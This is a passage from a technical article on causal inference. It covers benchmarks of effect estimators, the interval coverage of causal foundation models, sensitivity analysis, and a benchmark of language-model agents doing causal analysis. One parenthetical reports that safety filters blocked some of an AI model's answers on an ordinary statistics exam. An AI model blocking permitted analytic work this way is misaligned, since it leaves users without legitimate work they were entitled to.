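| PSID (2,490 men) | $1,794 | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

A placebo test casts doubt on the apparent success of modern methods on the CPS data. When Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings as the outcome, the experiment correctly gave an effect near zero. Every estimator that relied on survey respondents gave a large negative effect, even after trimming. One possible explanation is that 1975 earnings and employment are important confounders, which the main analysis adjusts for but the placebo test cannot. The other is that the trained men differed from similar-looking survey respondents in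 unrecorded ways.

Results from LaLonde's original, larger sample of men support the second explanation. In that sample, the modern estimators mostly gave negative effects, although the experiment found a positive one. Imbens and Xu conclude that the CPS subset is an outlier, and that its good results may have given researchers false confidence.

After trimming, most of the estimators gave similar estimates, whether or not those estimates matched the experiment's, so the choice of estimator mattered less than whether the two groups were comparable. Data can also pass a placebo test. In Imbens and Xu's example, a survey of Massachusetts lottery players with six years of earnings from before the win, the tests strongly supported the assumption of no hidden confounding.

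### Checking differences between people

Who benefits most is harder to estimate accurately than the average effect. Imbens and Xu used a causal forest to estimate the effect for each type of trained man, once with the experimental controls and once with the CPS respondents. The estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the experimental controls and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the CPS respondents. The CPS estimates were negative for more than a quarter of the trained men, even though the average estimate was close to the truth. In the trimmed sample the two sets of estimates roughly agreed, but the CPS estimates still had a much wider range.

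The benchmark in this comparison is itself an estimate from an experiment with only 445 men. A stricter test would be a new trial designed around the predicted difference. Medicine has examples of such trials, with predictions that came from ordinary subgroup analysis. *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models* (Schulman, Bynum and Wald, 2026) cites one from 2004, in which Taylor and others tested a combination of two heart failure drugs. Earlier trials had suggested that the combination helped Black patients in particular, so the new trial enrolled 1,050 Black patients. It ended early because 10.2% of those on placebo had died, compared with 6.2% of those on the drugs. This confirmed that the treatment worked in the predicted group, but the trial included no other patients, so it couldn't show whether the treatment worked less well for them.

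### Advertising trials at Facebook

The job-training data are small and old. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether modern data sets solve the problem, using 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The experiments measured 1,673 outcomes and contained about 7.9 billion records, each of one user in one experiment.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see the ad, or a control group, who could not. Only some of the test group saw it. The effect on those who saw it is the difference in outcomes between the two groups divided by the share of the test group that saw the ad.

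Gordon and colleagues then set the control group aside and compared users in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not. To adjust for differences between these users, they used over 5,000 features, such as age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of how each user would respond. They applied double machine learning and an older method that compares users with similar propensity scores. In both, they estimated the nuisance functions with deep neural networks.

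The results are reported as lift, the percentage by which an ad raises the share of exposed users who take some action. If 3% of exposed users buy and 2% would have bought without the ad, the lift is 50%.

| Action | Median lift in the trials | Double machine learning | Propensity score method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
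| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser who relied on double machine learning would typically have thought the ads several times as effective as they were. Estimates for individual campaigns were worse than these medians suggest, because some were too low and others too high. For purchases, the typical gap between the estimated lift and the trial's lift was 57 percentage points. Across all outcomes, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the trial's in about three quarters of cases. Adjustment still helped, since both methods usually came closer to the trial than a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed users did.

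Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook decides who sees an ad by running an auction each time a space becomes available, and it doesn't keep all the information that determines the winner. The missing information can act as a hidden confounder. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because a better model of the same features might have done somewhat better. But Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that used detailed records of individual bids and recovered the result of a trial. Both methods also did better on campaigns aimed at new customers than on those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser and may be likely to buy anyway.

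### Tests with simulated outcomes

A trial can show that an estimate is wrong, but not how wrong it is for each person. Researchers who need individual effects therefore often fit a flexible model to real data and use it to generate outcomes with and without treatment.

de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans (2024), in *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference*, do this in a way that fixes the average effect in advance. They first specify how outcomes are distributed in the whole population under each treatment, then add a model of how outcomes depend on people's features that leaves those distributions unchanged. This lets them test whether an effect model carries over to a new population. They repeatedly train the model on simulated data from one population, use it to estimate the average effect in another, and run a statistical test of whether the estimates match the known answer. An average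 error of 5, they point out, does not tell anyone whether a model has passed. Their test does give a verdict, but only on the average, where errors for different individuals can cancel.

In September 2026, Stith and colleagues used simulated outcomes to compare the first three causal foundation models with traditional estimators. Their benchmark, RealCause-Lalonde, is based on data from LaLonde's trained men and the same two surveys, with 16,177 people in the CPS version and 2,675 in the PSID version. They ran every method on ten simulated datasets for each version. They gave the traditional estimators 15 minutes of automatic tuning for each nuisance function and ran the foundation models as downloaded.

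The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in individual effects, in thousands of dollars, and the error in the average effect as a fraction of the true average.

| Method | Individual error, CPS | Individual error, PSID | Average effect, CPS | Average effect, PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 seconds |
| T-learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 30 minutes |
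| Double machine learning | 9.96 | 15.45 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 30 minutes |
| Propensity weighting | – | – | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 2 minutes |
| X-learner | 11.90 | 20.30 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 45 minutes |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 seconds |
| DR-learner | 13.45 | 24.09 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 30 minutes |

CausalPFN and the T-learner estimated individual effects almost equally well, but CausalPFN was about a hundred times faster. Simple propensity weighting had the best average rank for estimating the average effect. Do-PFN and CausalFM estimated the average effect at only about a tenth of its true size or less. Their errors hardly varied between simulations, so Stith and colleagues attribute them to a systematic bias.

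These results don't measure how well any method handles hidden confounding, because the simulator computes outcomes only from recorded features, which guarantees ignorability. The placebo tests gave reason to doubt ignorability in the real data behind the benchmark. A regulator who has decided that the records contain every important confounder could use the ranking to choose a method, but could not use it to make that decision. The ranking also doesn't reflect any advantage Do-PFN may gain by allowing for missing confounders.

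### Intervals that are too narrow

A regulator also needs to know how far off an estimate might be, and several studies in 2026 found that causal foundation models were overconfident. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) used two real medical data sets to simulate data that satisfied all the identifying assumptions. In one scenario the treatment, a procedure on the pancreatic duct, lowered the risk of pancreatitis by 6.2 percentage points. They drew 1,000 samples of 200 patients each and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true effect.

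| Method | Coverage | Average bias, percentage points | Average width of interval, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting with logistic regression | 94.9% | 0.5 | 21.2 |
| CausalPFN | 76.3% | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| No adjustment | 76.8% | 5.9 | 19.0 |

CausalPFN's estimates had half the bias of the unadjusted comparison, but its intervals were so narrow that they missed the true effect as often as the unadjusted comparison's intervals did. Removing the bias would have raised coverage only to 84.7%. The test somewhat favored logistic regression because every confounder was binary.

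Stith and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Mourao and colleagues applied CausalPFN's optional calibration step. Later results suggest that calibration would not have solved the problem. On a standard set of 40 simulated data sets, Schulman and colleagues found that CausalPFN's 95% interval for the average effect contained the true value in 18 cases without calibration and only 8 with it.

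Their explanation is that CausalPFN treats its errors for different people as independent when it averages their effects. Suppose a network estimates the drug's effect for each of 400 patients, with a typical error of 0.5. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the error of the average would be 0.5/√400 = 0.025. But suppose the estimates also share an error, typically 0.1, because the network got something wrong about the whole hospital. The shared error does not cancel, so the real error of the average is about 0.10. The reported 95% interval is then about four times too narrow and contains the truth only about 37% of the time.

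In general, for a group of k people, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is

2Φ(1.96 × √(m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ρ is the correlation between errors for two people, and m is the reported variance for one person divided by the actual mean squared error. (The formula assumes normal errors that are zero on average.) In the 40 data sets, m was 1.63, so the intervals for individuals were wider than necessary, and ρ was only 0.02. With 4,802 people, the formula predicts coverage of 20%, exactly what Schulman and colleagues observed. Intervals for individuals can therefore look cautious while the interval for the average is badly wrong.

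They trained two small extra networks that use CausalPFN's output to predict the average effect for a whole group at once. Across 240 data sets from six benchmarks, the two networks' intervals contained the true average effect 90% and 89% of the time, compared with 53% for CausalPFN's intervals. CausalPFN's low coverage is a separate problem from the one Melnychuk and colleagues found, in which the simulated training data bias the estimate itself.

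Two studies from November 2026 point to further weaknesses. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* notes that models such as CausalPFN are never trained on both outcomes of the same simulated person, so their estimated effects contain the noise of both outcomes. A model trained on both together can learn from fewer people, because the shared noise cancels. *FADO* tested a pretrained network on simulated problems with known answers. The network's 95% intervals contained the true answer 82% of the time on linear problems where the data could determine the effects, but only 39% of the time where they could not. The intervals were wider where the network's errors were larger, so they were useful for ranking estimates by reliability even though they were too narrow.

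### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Even a well-calibrated version of CausalPFN assumes that the records contain every confounder. Sensitivity analysis drops that assumption and estimates how much the estimated effect would change if there were a hidden confounder of a given strength.

Suppose the hospital recorded severity, and the regulator's analyst estimates that one more unit of the drug raises recovery by 1. A critic suggests that doctors also considered the patients' frailty, which nobody recorded. The analyst can describe the strength of this hidden factor with two numbers:

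- R_T, the share of the variation in dose left over after accounting for severity that frailty explains
- R_Y, the share of the variation in recovery left over after accounting for dose and severity that frailty explains

In a linear model, the estimate is then wrong by

√(R_Y × R_T / (1 − R_T)) × (spread of leftover recovery / spread of leftover dose).

In the dose example, both standard deviations are 1. The error can go in either direction, so the analyst gets a range of possible true effects, even before allowing for sampling error.

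| Share of leftover variation frailty explains, in both dose and recovery | Possible true effect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 25% | 0.71 to 1.29 |
| 50% | 0.29 to 1.71 |
| 62% | 0 to 2 |

Frailty would therefore have to explain about 62% of the leftover variation in both dose and recovery before the drug could be useless. To judge whether that is plausible, the analyst can compare frailty with severity. Severity explains half of the variation in dose, and two thirds of the variation in recovery that remains after accounting for dose. If a hidden factor explained the same two shares, the true effect would be between 0.18 and 1.82. To claim that the drug is useless, the critic would have to argue that doctors relied on an unrecorded factor even more important than severity.

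Experts still have to judge whether such a factor exists, but this calculation turns a vague objection into a specific claim they can debate. Machine learning researchers have also begun to automate the analysis. Stith and colleagues describe a pretrained network by Javurek and others (2026) that takes a data set and directly returns bounds on the effect.

### Language models as analysts

Many people now ask a language model to do the whole analysis, including deciding whether the data can answer the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests language models on this task. For each case, a program draws a random structural causal model and generates a table of data from it. A language model then turns the causal graph into a story, and automated checks compare the story with the graph. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and soil permeability, which is not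 recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion.

The agent gets the story, the data and a question. It can write and run code but has no internet access. For some variables, the data include several noisy measurements but exact values for only a few rows. The questions cover prediction, the effects of interventions and counterfactuals. The agent must abstain if the graph does not identify the requested effect, and it also fails if it abstains when the effect is identifiable.

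Leban and colleagues gave twelve agents a realistic exam of 100 tasks, with a mix of problems modeled on real data sets, and a hard exam of 200 tasks. Each agent took both exams three times. The pass rate is the share of correct answers on questions with a definite right answer, including questions about whether to abstain. These questions make up about a third of the realistic exam and half of the hard one. The overall score also counts errors in numerical estimates and intervals, and a lower score is better. The table shows eight of the agents.

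| Agent | Pass rate, realistic | Overall score, realistic | Pass rate, hard | Overall score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.21 | 90.4% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 0.35 | 65.2% | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.56 | 69.0% | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 0.28 | 64.5% | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 0.28 | 83.9% | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.27 | 73.0% | 0.56 |
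| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 0.29 | 85.4% | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 0.66 | 47.4% | 1.59 |

(Safety filters blocked some of Claude Fable 5.1's answers on the realistic exam, which lowered its pass rate. The hard exam left out cases that had triggered the filters in an earlier check.)

GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions on both exams but came fourth overall on the hard one, where its intervals were poor. Every agent did worst on intervals. Their 95% intervals contained the true average effect less than 95% of the time on both exams, and in three quarters of the misses the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow.

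All the agents could work out the graph from the story. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because the graph contained an instrument, such as the subsidy in the farming story. The supply shortage in the dose example revealed the drug's effect only because each unit of the drug helps every patient equally. A graph does not contain that information, so a careful analyst would have to abstain or state the extra assumption. Some agents answered nearly all the identifiable questions correctly but abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

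CausalDS is easier than real work in one important way, because its stories mention every relevant cause, including the unrecorded ones, whereas Facebook's analysts had no such list. An agent could score perfectly on CausalDS and still trust a confounded estimate if nobody told it about the confounder.

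## How the choice of variables, data and tests differs between the goals

The ward head, the developer and the regulator can all start from the same records and use the same method. Suppose an analyst fits four linear regressions to a very large sample from the first hospital, each predicting recovery from a different set of inputs.

| Inputs | Coefficient on dose | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
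| T | 0 | 3 |
| T and C | 1 | 1 |
| T and S | 0 | 0.75 |
| T, C and S | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the regression on dose and severity gives the drug's true effect, but both regressions that include the lab reading predict better. Adding the lab reading to the regression on dose and severity halves the prediction error but also halves the coefficient on dose.

Suppose two patients have the same severity and the same reading, but one had one more unit of the drug. The extra unit raises the reading by one, so that patient's total noise must be one unit lower for the readings to be equal. On average, half of this difference is in recovery (U_Y) and half is in the measurement (U_S), so the patient's recovery is only half a unit better.

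The regulator therefore has to leave the reading out. The developer will want to include it, unless the instrument at a new hospital may be off by more than about 1.4 units, the break-even point calculated earlier.

A correct causal answer can also be a poor forecast. Mean recovery under do(T = t) is t. As a prediction for the patients in the records, t has an error of −2C + U_Y, which gives an average squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. Always predicting 0 gives only 3. The prediction t does worse because patients on high doses were sicker than average, which t does not reflect. If a lottery assigned doses with the same variance, the average squared error of t would still be 5, but that of always predicting 0 would rise to 7.

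### Four kinds of variable

Severity is a confounder, and everyone in the example uses it. The regulator must adjust for it but isn't interested in its coefficient. The ward head averages over the severities of all the patients, or uses one patient's severity to predict that patient's recovery. The developer includes it because it is a parent of recovery. In an anticausal task, though, a developer may use Chaibub Neto's method to remove a confounder's influence, such as the effect of age on a symptom used to predict disease severity.

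A mediator, a variable through which the treatment acts, separates the goals more sharply. In the earlier case, the drug works only by raising its concentration in the blood, with M = 0.5T + U_M and Y = 2M − 2C + U_Y. If severity is now recorded, the parents of recovery are concentration and severity, and the best prediction from dose, concentration and severity is 2M − 2C. The dose gets no weight, although each unit of it raises recovery by one. The model is correct, because the dose adds no information about recovery once we know the concentration and severity.

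The developer should keep the concentration, because it reduces the error from 5 to 1 and protects against some shifts. If another hospital uses a tablet that the body absorbs half as well, the error of 2M − 2C is still 1, while the error of T − 2C rises from 5 to 5.5. The regulator should leave the concentration out, since adjusting for it removes the whole effect. A regulator who asks how much of the effect bypasses the concentration would include it and correctly find none. The ward head needs both equations, one to predict the concentration from the dose and one to predict recovery from the concentration. Someone who types a higher dose into the developer's software but leaves the concentration unchanged will see no change in the predicted recovery, and may conclude that the dose is irrelevant.

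The supply shortage described earlier was an instrument. Suppose the instrument is now Z, the amount of the drug the pharmacy has in stock, and that Z accounts for half of the variance of U_T. If severity is recorded, Z adds nothing to the developer's prediction. Adjusting for Z raises the standard error of the regulator's estimate by 41%, because it removes half of the accidental variation in dose that the estimate depends on.

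If nobody recorded severity, adjusting for the stock moves the coefficient on dose from 0 to −0.33, further from the true value of 1, even though the prediction error falls from 3 to 2.33. A high dose that the stock does not explain is a stronger sign of severe illness, which improves prediction but distorts the estimate of the drug's effect. The regulator should instead use the stock as an instrument, like the shortage, which gives the correct effect of 1. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) lists instruments among the techniques that support decisions when confounders are unmeasured. The ward head could also consider changing the stock itself, since the hospital could order more.

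The lab reading is a consequence of the outcome, so the ward head can use it only as something to predict. The regulator also has to check whether the data were selected by that reading. If the hospital kept only the files of patients with good readings, the selection would bias the estimated effect in much the same way as adjusting for the reading.

### Data, assumptions and tests

The goals also differ in what an analyst must collect and assume, and in how anyone could find out that the result is wrong.

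| | Interventional prediction | Invariant prediction | Effect estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | The outcome under do(T = t), for many possible actions | A rule for predicting the outcome that stays accurate in new environments | One chosen effect, such as the ATE, with an interval |
| Data needed | Records and a causal graph, or results of many interventions | Data from several environments, or a few labeled cases from the new one | Treatment, outcome and all confounders, or else an instrument or a trial |
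| Central assumption | The action leaves the other mechanisms unchanged | The relation the rule uses is the same in the new environment | No hidden confounding, and enough overlap |
| Validation | Carry out an action that was absent from the training data | Test in an environment that was absent from the training data | Compare with a trial, run placebo tests, analyze sensitivity |
| Typical failure | Wrong predictions for actions unlike those already tried | A kind of shift that the training environments did not contain | A narrow interval around a biased estimate |

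Held-out accuracy, the usual test in machine learning, is not in the table. To measure it, researchers set aside some cases at random, train a model on the rest and calculate its error on the held-out cases. This shows whether the model has overfitted, but the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* makes the general point that a model can raise this kind of accuracy by using any correlation that helps prediction, including those an intervention would break.

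In the dose example, ranking the four regressions by held-out accuracy would put the only one with the right effect third. The developer can't use held-out accuracy to judge whether the reading is safe to use, because the instrument was equally accurate for the training patients and the held-out ones. The ward head can't use it to judge what happens under a new dosing policy, because a doctor chose the dose of every held-out patient. Even with the right inputs, held-out accuracy is a weak check on an effect. The shrunken rule 0.9T − 1.8C, described earlier, predicts almost as well as T − 2C, but its coefficient on dose is 10% too low.

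In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) trained three kinds of machine learning model on simulated observational data about lung cancer, first with smoking and diet as inputs and then with lung volume added. Lung volume was a collider, a variable affected by two others, so including it distorted the apparent effect of smoking. The models with lung volume predicted better than those without it on new observational data, but worse in a simulated randomized trial.

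Pichler and Hartig also tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each type of model, on data with 100 features and few observations. The settings that predicted best were not the ones that estimated effects best. But this conflict was small compared with the benefit of choosing inputs by the back-door criterion, and they conclude that prediction and explanation are less at odds than people assume. Their conclusion applies when someone knows the causal graph and uses it to choose the inputs, since held-out accuracy can't be used to identify those inputs.

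### Reading a model's weights as effects

People often train a model to predict and then interpret its coefficients as causal effects. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which any predictive model, even a black box, can be interpreted causally. The inputs must include all the direct causes of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. The change in the model's prediction when one input changes and the others stay fixed is then a causal effect.

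A coefficient may not be the effect the reader has in mind. The rule T − 2C meets both conditions. Its coefficient on dose, 1, is the whole effect of the drug. Its coefficient on severity, −2, is the effect of severity with the dose held fixed, which Li and colleagues call a controlled direct effect. The total effect of severity is only −1, as in the vaccine example, because doctors give sicker patients more of the drug. A reader who took both coefficients as total effects would be right about the drug but would think severity was twice as harmful as it is.

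Importance scores match effects even less closely. A common method shuffles the values of one input among the patients and records how much the prediction error grows. For the most accurate rule in the dose example, (T − 2C + S)/2, shuffling the dose adds 1 to the error, while shuffling severity or the lab reading adds 2. The lab reading therefore gets twice the importance score of the dose, although changing the reading has no effect on the patient.

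Even with the reading left out, an input's importance depends on how much the input varies, so it doesn't measure effect size. In the rule T − 2C, the importance of the dose is 4. If the hospital gave nearly everyone the same dose, reducing the variance of the dose from 2 to 0.02, its importance would fall to 0.04, but the drug would work as well as before.

Pichler and Hartig avoid this by measuring the average slope of a model's predictions with respect to an input. Even so, some models divide an effect between correlated inputs. In one of their simulations, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and consider only some of the inputs at each split, assigned a substantial part of the effect to the wrong input. A plain neural network was nearly unbiased, but became biased when they added dropout, a common technique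 that switches off parts of the network during training.

### Highest risk or greatest benefit

Many organizations that can't treat everyone choose the people with the worst predicted outcomes. Ordinary records are enough to predict who will do badly without treatment, but predicting who would gain most from it requires estimates of the CATE. In the dose example, both ways of choosing work equally well because every patient gains one unit per unit of dose. Usually effects vary, and the available treatment may not help the people at highest risk.

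In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied reminders to college students in New York to renew their financial aid applications. Two randomized trials, with over 53,000 students in total, showed that the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. If the college could remind only some students, choosing those least likely to apply on their own would do very poorly, choosing those most likely to apply would do well, and choosing those in the middle would do best. For 2017, Athey and colleagues estimate that their preferred rule would achieve about 75% of the total benefit by reminding half of the students.

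This pattern is natural for a mild push towards a yes-or-no action. Suppose a reminder adds 0.5 to every student's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of applying. A student with a 1% chance then gains 0.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a student at 10%, 12.2 at 50% and 3.7 at 90%. Athey and colleagues found that a simple model of this form, built on predictions of who would apply without a reminder, was substantially better than a causal forest at choosing which students to remind, because the forest's estimates were noisy.

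The same calculation shows when an ordinary prediction is enough. If few people buy a product and even the likeliest buyers have a 10% chance, then everyone is on the rising part of the curve, and ranking people by their chance of buying also ranks them by how much an advertisement would sway them. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) generalize this in *The Amenability Framework*, where they call a person's tendency to be influenced "amenability". A score ranks people correctly if it depends on their characteristics only through amenability and always rises with it. Such a score can even outperform direct estimates of the effect, which are very noisy when an advertisement sways only 200 or 300 people in 100,000, as in one campaign they cite. But an organization without an experiment has to assume the link between score and amenability, and a college that assumed the students least likely to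 apply were the most amenable would have been wrong.

Evidence from medicine and social policy generally favors choosing whom to treat by expected benefit rather than by risk, but it is weaker than it first looks. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a reanalysis of a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. The treatment reduced cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points among patients with a systolic pressure of at least 130, and by 9.36 points among those whom a causal forest expected to benefit. However, Inoue is one of the originators of this approach, and the trial did not assign patients by either rule.

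Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared targeting by risk with targeting by estimated benefit, using data from five randomized trials on grants to very poor families, job training, sore throats after surgery, headaches and school class sizes. With the features recorded in the trials, targeting by estimated benefit was significantly better only in the class-size trial. In the other four, the data were too limited to show which strategy was better.

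Sharma and Wilder then simulated much better predictions by letting the model use each person's actual outcome. With these predictions, targeting by benefit did clearly better in all five trials. It usually still did better after they biased the estimates by deleting up to 40% of the most favorable cases among the treated and a similar share of the least favorable among the untreated. The simulation probably exaggerates the gain, because it ranks people partly by luck. But it suggests that noise is the main obstacle to targeting by benefit and that confounding is a lesser one.

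Targeting by risk may be right for policymakers who care more about helping the worst off than about the total benefit, but that preference would have to be strong. In the simulated cases where targeting by benefit worked at all, risk usually became the better guide only if a policymaker valued a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, similarly found that choosing recipients of cash transfers in Kenya by deprivation alone made sense only for a planner with extremely redistributive preferences.

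### When a biased estimate is good enough

A score can help decide whom to treat without giving the size of anyone's treatment effect. *Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría, 2022) distinguishes three tasks for a score: estimating people's effects, ranking people by their effects, and classifying their effects as above or below a threshold. A hospital that treats everyone who would benefit enough only needs to classify its patients.

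Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue from this that an accurate estimate is not necessary for a good decision. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Treatment is worth giving if its effect exceeds some threshold, such as its cost.
2. An error in the estimate does harm only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Overestimating an effect that is already above it makes the right choice more likely.
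3. Confounded records are often far more plentiful than data from trials, so estimates from them vary less by chance.
4. A biased estimate from many records can therefore lead to better decisions than an unbiased estimate from a small trial.

We can test this on the dose example. Suppose one more unit of the drug is worth its side effects if it raises mean recovery by more than 0.5. The true effect is 1, so the right decision is to raise the dose. We could estimate the effect from a trial of 80 patients, half on the usual dose and half on one unit more, which gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.5. Or we could regress recovery on dose in tens of thousands of records that omit severity. The regression's result depends on whether doctors gave more of the drug to sicker patients, as in the original example, or to healthier ones (T = −C + U_T).

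| Source | Average estimate | Mean squared error | Chance of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 1 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Records, more drug for healthier patients | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Records, more drug for sicker patients | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The confounded estimate in the second row has four times the mean squared error of the trial, yet it always leads to the right decision. In the third row, an error of the same size always leads to the wrong one. So a decision-maker can't use mean squared error to choose between estimates. *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026) therefore scores estimators separately for rollout decisions, by regret, the benefit lost through wrong choices. Here the regret is 0.08 units of recovery per patient for the trial, 0 for the helpful records and 0.5 for the harmful ones.

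McFowland (2022), in a *Commentary* on the paper, accepts the distinction but objects that in practice one generally can't tell whether a bias is helpful or harmful. The objection is serious, but knowledge of the causal graph can sometimes answer it. A ward head who knows that sicker patients got more of the drug also knows that the records understate its benefit. An estimated effect above 0.5 would therefore have justified a higher dose, while an estimate below 0.5 would not have shown whether to raise the dose. The decision-maker needs some causal knowledge, but doesn't need to know the size of the effect. Kern et al. (2025) make the related point that an automated decision system may be optimizing the wrong quantity unless the effect is identifiable.

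The argument is also safest for a single decision that is not close. If many patients' effects lie near the threshold, even a small bias changes many choices. When a decision depends on several estimates, it is harder to see which biases matter. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) describes a simulated cost-effectiveness analysis in which the conclusion was correct on average despite a biased input. It also warns that one biased input can reverse the conclusion in more complex models.

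Even without confounding, the best-fitting estimate of a treatment's effects may not lead to the best decisions. Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) prove in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making* that for any neural network of fixed design, there is some pattern of effects for which this happens. Suppose a drug changes recovery by −5 in mild cases, +1 in moderate cases and +1 in severe cases, with equal numbers of each, and a hospital estimates the effect as a straight-line function of severity. The line with the smallest squared error gives −4, −1 and 2, so moderately ill patients would go without a drug that helps them. A line giving −1, 1 and 3 has more than three times the squared error but leads to the right decision for every group.

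The conflict arises because the straight line cannot match the true effects. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data would avoid it, but hospitals may want simple models that doctors can understand. Frauen and colleagues propose choosing the estimate g that minimizes

(1 − γ) × E[(τ(X) − g(X))²] − γ × E[τ(X) if g(X) > 0, otherwise 0].

The first part is the usual error in the CATE estimate, and the second rewards treating people who benefit. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary effect estimation, while with γ = 1 only the decisions count.

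The regulator has less freedom to make this tradeoff, because other people will use the published estimate to make their own decisions. An estimate of 2 leads to the right choice where the threshold is 0.5, but it would wrongly lead doctors to raise the dose at a hospital where the drug is scarce and an extra unit is worth giving only if it brings a gain of at least 1.5.

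## When success at one goal carries over to another

The ward head, the developer and the regulator need different variables, data and tests, but their problems overlap. A regulator who has measured an effect in one population may want to know its size in another, which is a problem of distribution shift. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently robust predictor must contain a causal model. If so, a developer who built such a predictor would also have the answers to the ward head's questions.

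### Carrying an effect to a new population

Suppose a randomized drug trial enrolls equal numbers of young and old patients. The drug raises recovery by 2 units in the young and by 0 in the old, so the average effect is 1. In a country where 80% of patients are old, the average effect would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4. The trial's estimate is correct for its participants, and a larger trial with the same mix of ages would not bring it closer to 0.4.

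Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if experiments in one population, together with observational data from both, determine its value in the other. To decide this, they use a selection diagram. This is a causal graph that the two populations share, with an extra node S that has an arrow into every variable whose equation or noise might differ between them. In the example, S points to age but not to recovery. The effect can then be carried over by reweighting:

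P*(y | do(t)) = Σ_a P(y | do(t), a) P*(a),

where a is age and the star marks the new population. The argument has three premises.

1. Patients of a given age respond to the drug in the same way in both populations.
2. The trial included enough patients of each age to measure their response.
3. We know how ages are distributed in the new population.

The first premise is the hardest to defend. It would be false if old patients in the new country also took a medicine that interacts with the drug, and researchers could not detect this from the trial's data. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing where two populations differ is more demanding than knowing the causal graph of either one.

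Reweighting by the wrong variable can also give a wrong answer. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a study that recorded language skill instead of age. Suppose 80% of the old patients in our trial and 20% of the young were fluent in the local language. Fluency doesn't change how the drug works, but the effect is 0.4 among fluent patients and 1.6 among the others, because most fluent patients are old. The table shows the results of reweighting these two effects for two possible new populations.

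| How the new population differs | Share old | Share fluent | True average effect | Effect after reweighting by fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the young are fluent too | 50% | 80% | 1 | 0.64 |
| More people are old | 80% | 68% | 0.4 | 0.78 |

The trial's average needed no correction in the first population but a larger correction in the second. With data on fluency alone, the analyst can't tell which situation applies.

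Some differences between hospitals don't change the effect of a treatment. In the dose example, the second hospital's doctors ignore severity, so S points to the dose. The effect of the dose is still 1, because an intervention on the dose overrides the doctors' habits. But the same change makes the developer's prediction of recovery from dose alone unreliable. The two hospitals can therefore be similar enough for a regulator who needs the effect of the dose, but not for a developer who needs to predict recovery.

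Accurate effect estimation thus carries over only with extra knowledge. The regulator needs the effect in each relevant group, not just the average, and a reason to believe that these group effects are the same across populations. The test by de Vassimon Manela and colleagues assumes they are. An estimator that passes can remain accurate when the mix of patients changes, but it could still fail if the drug worked differently on the new patients.

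### When the answer can only be bounded

Suppose instead that the trial enrolled only young patients, and 70% of them recovered on the drug. If everyone in the older country took it, the young, who make up 20% of the population, would contribute 0.2 × 70% = 14 percentage points to the overall recovery rate. The old could contribute anything from 0 to 80 points, so the overall rate would be between 14% and 94%. If only 20% of the population were old, the range would be 56% to 76%.

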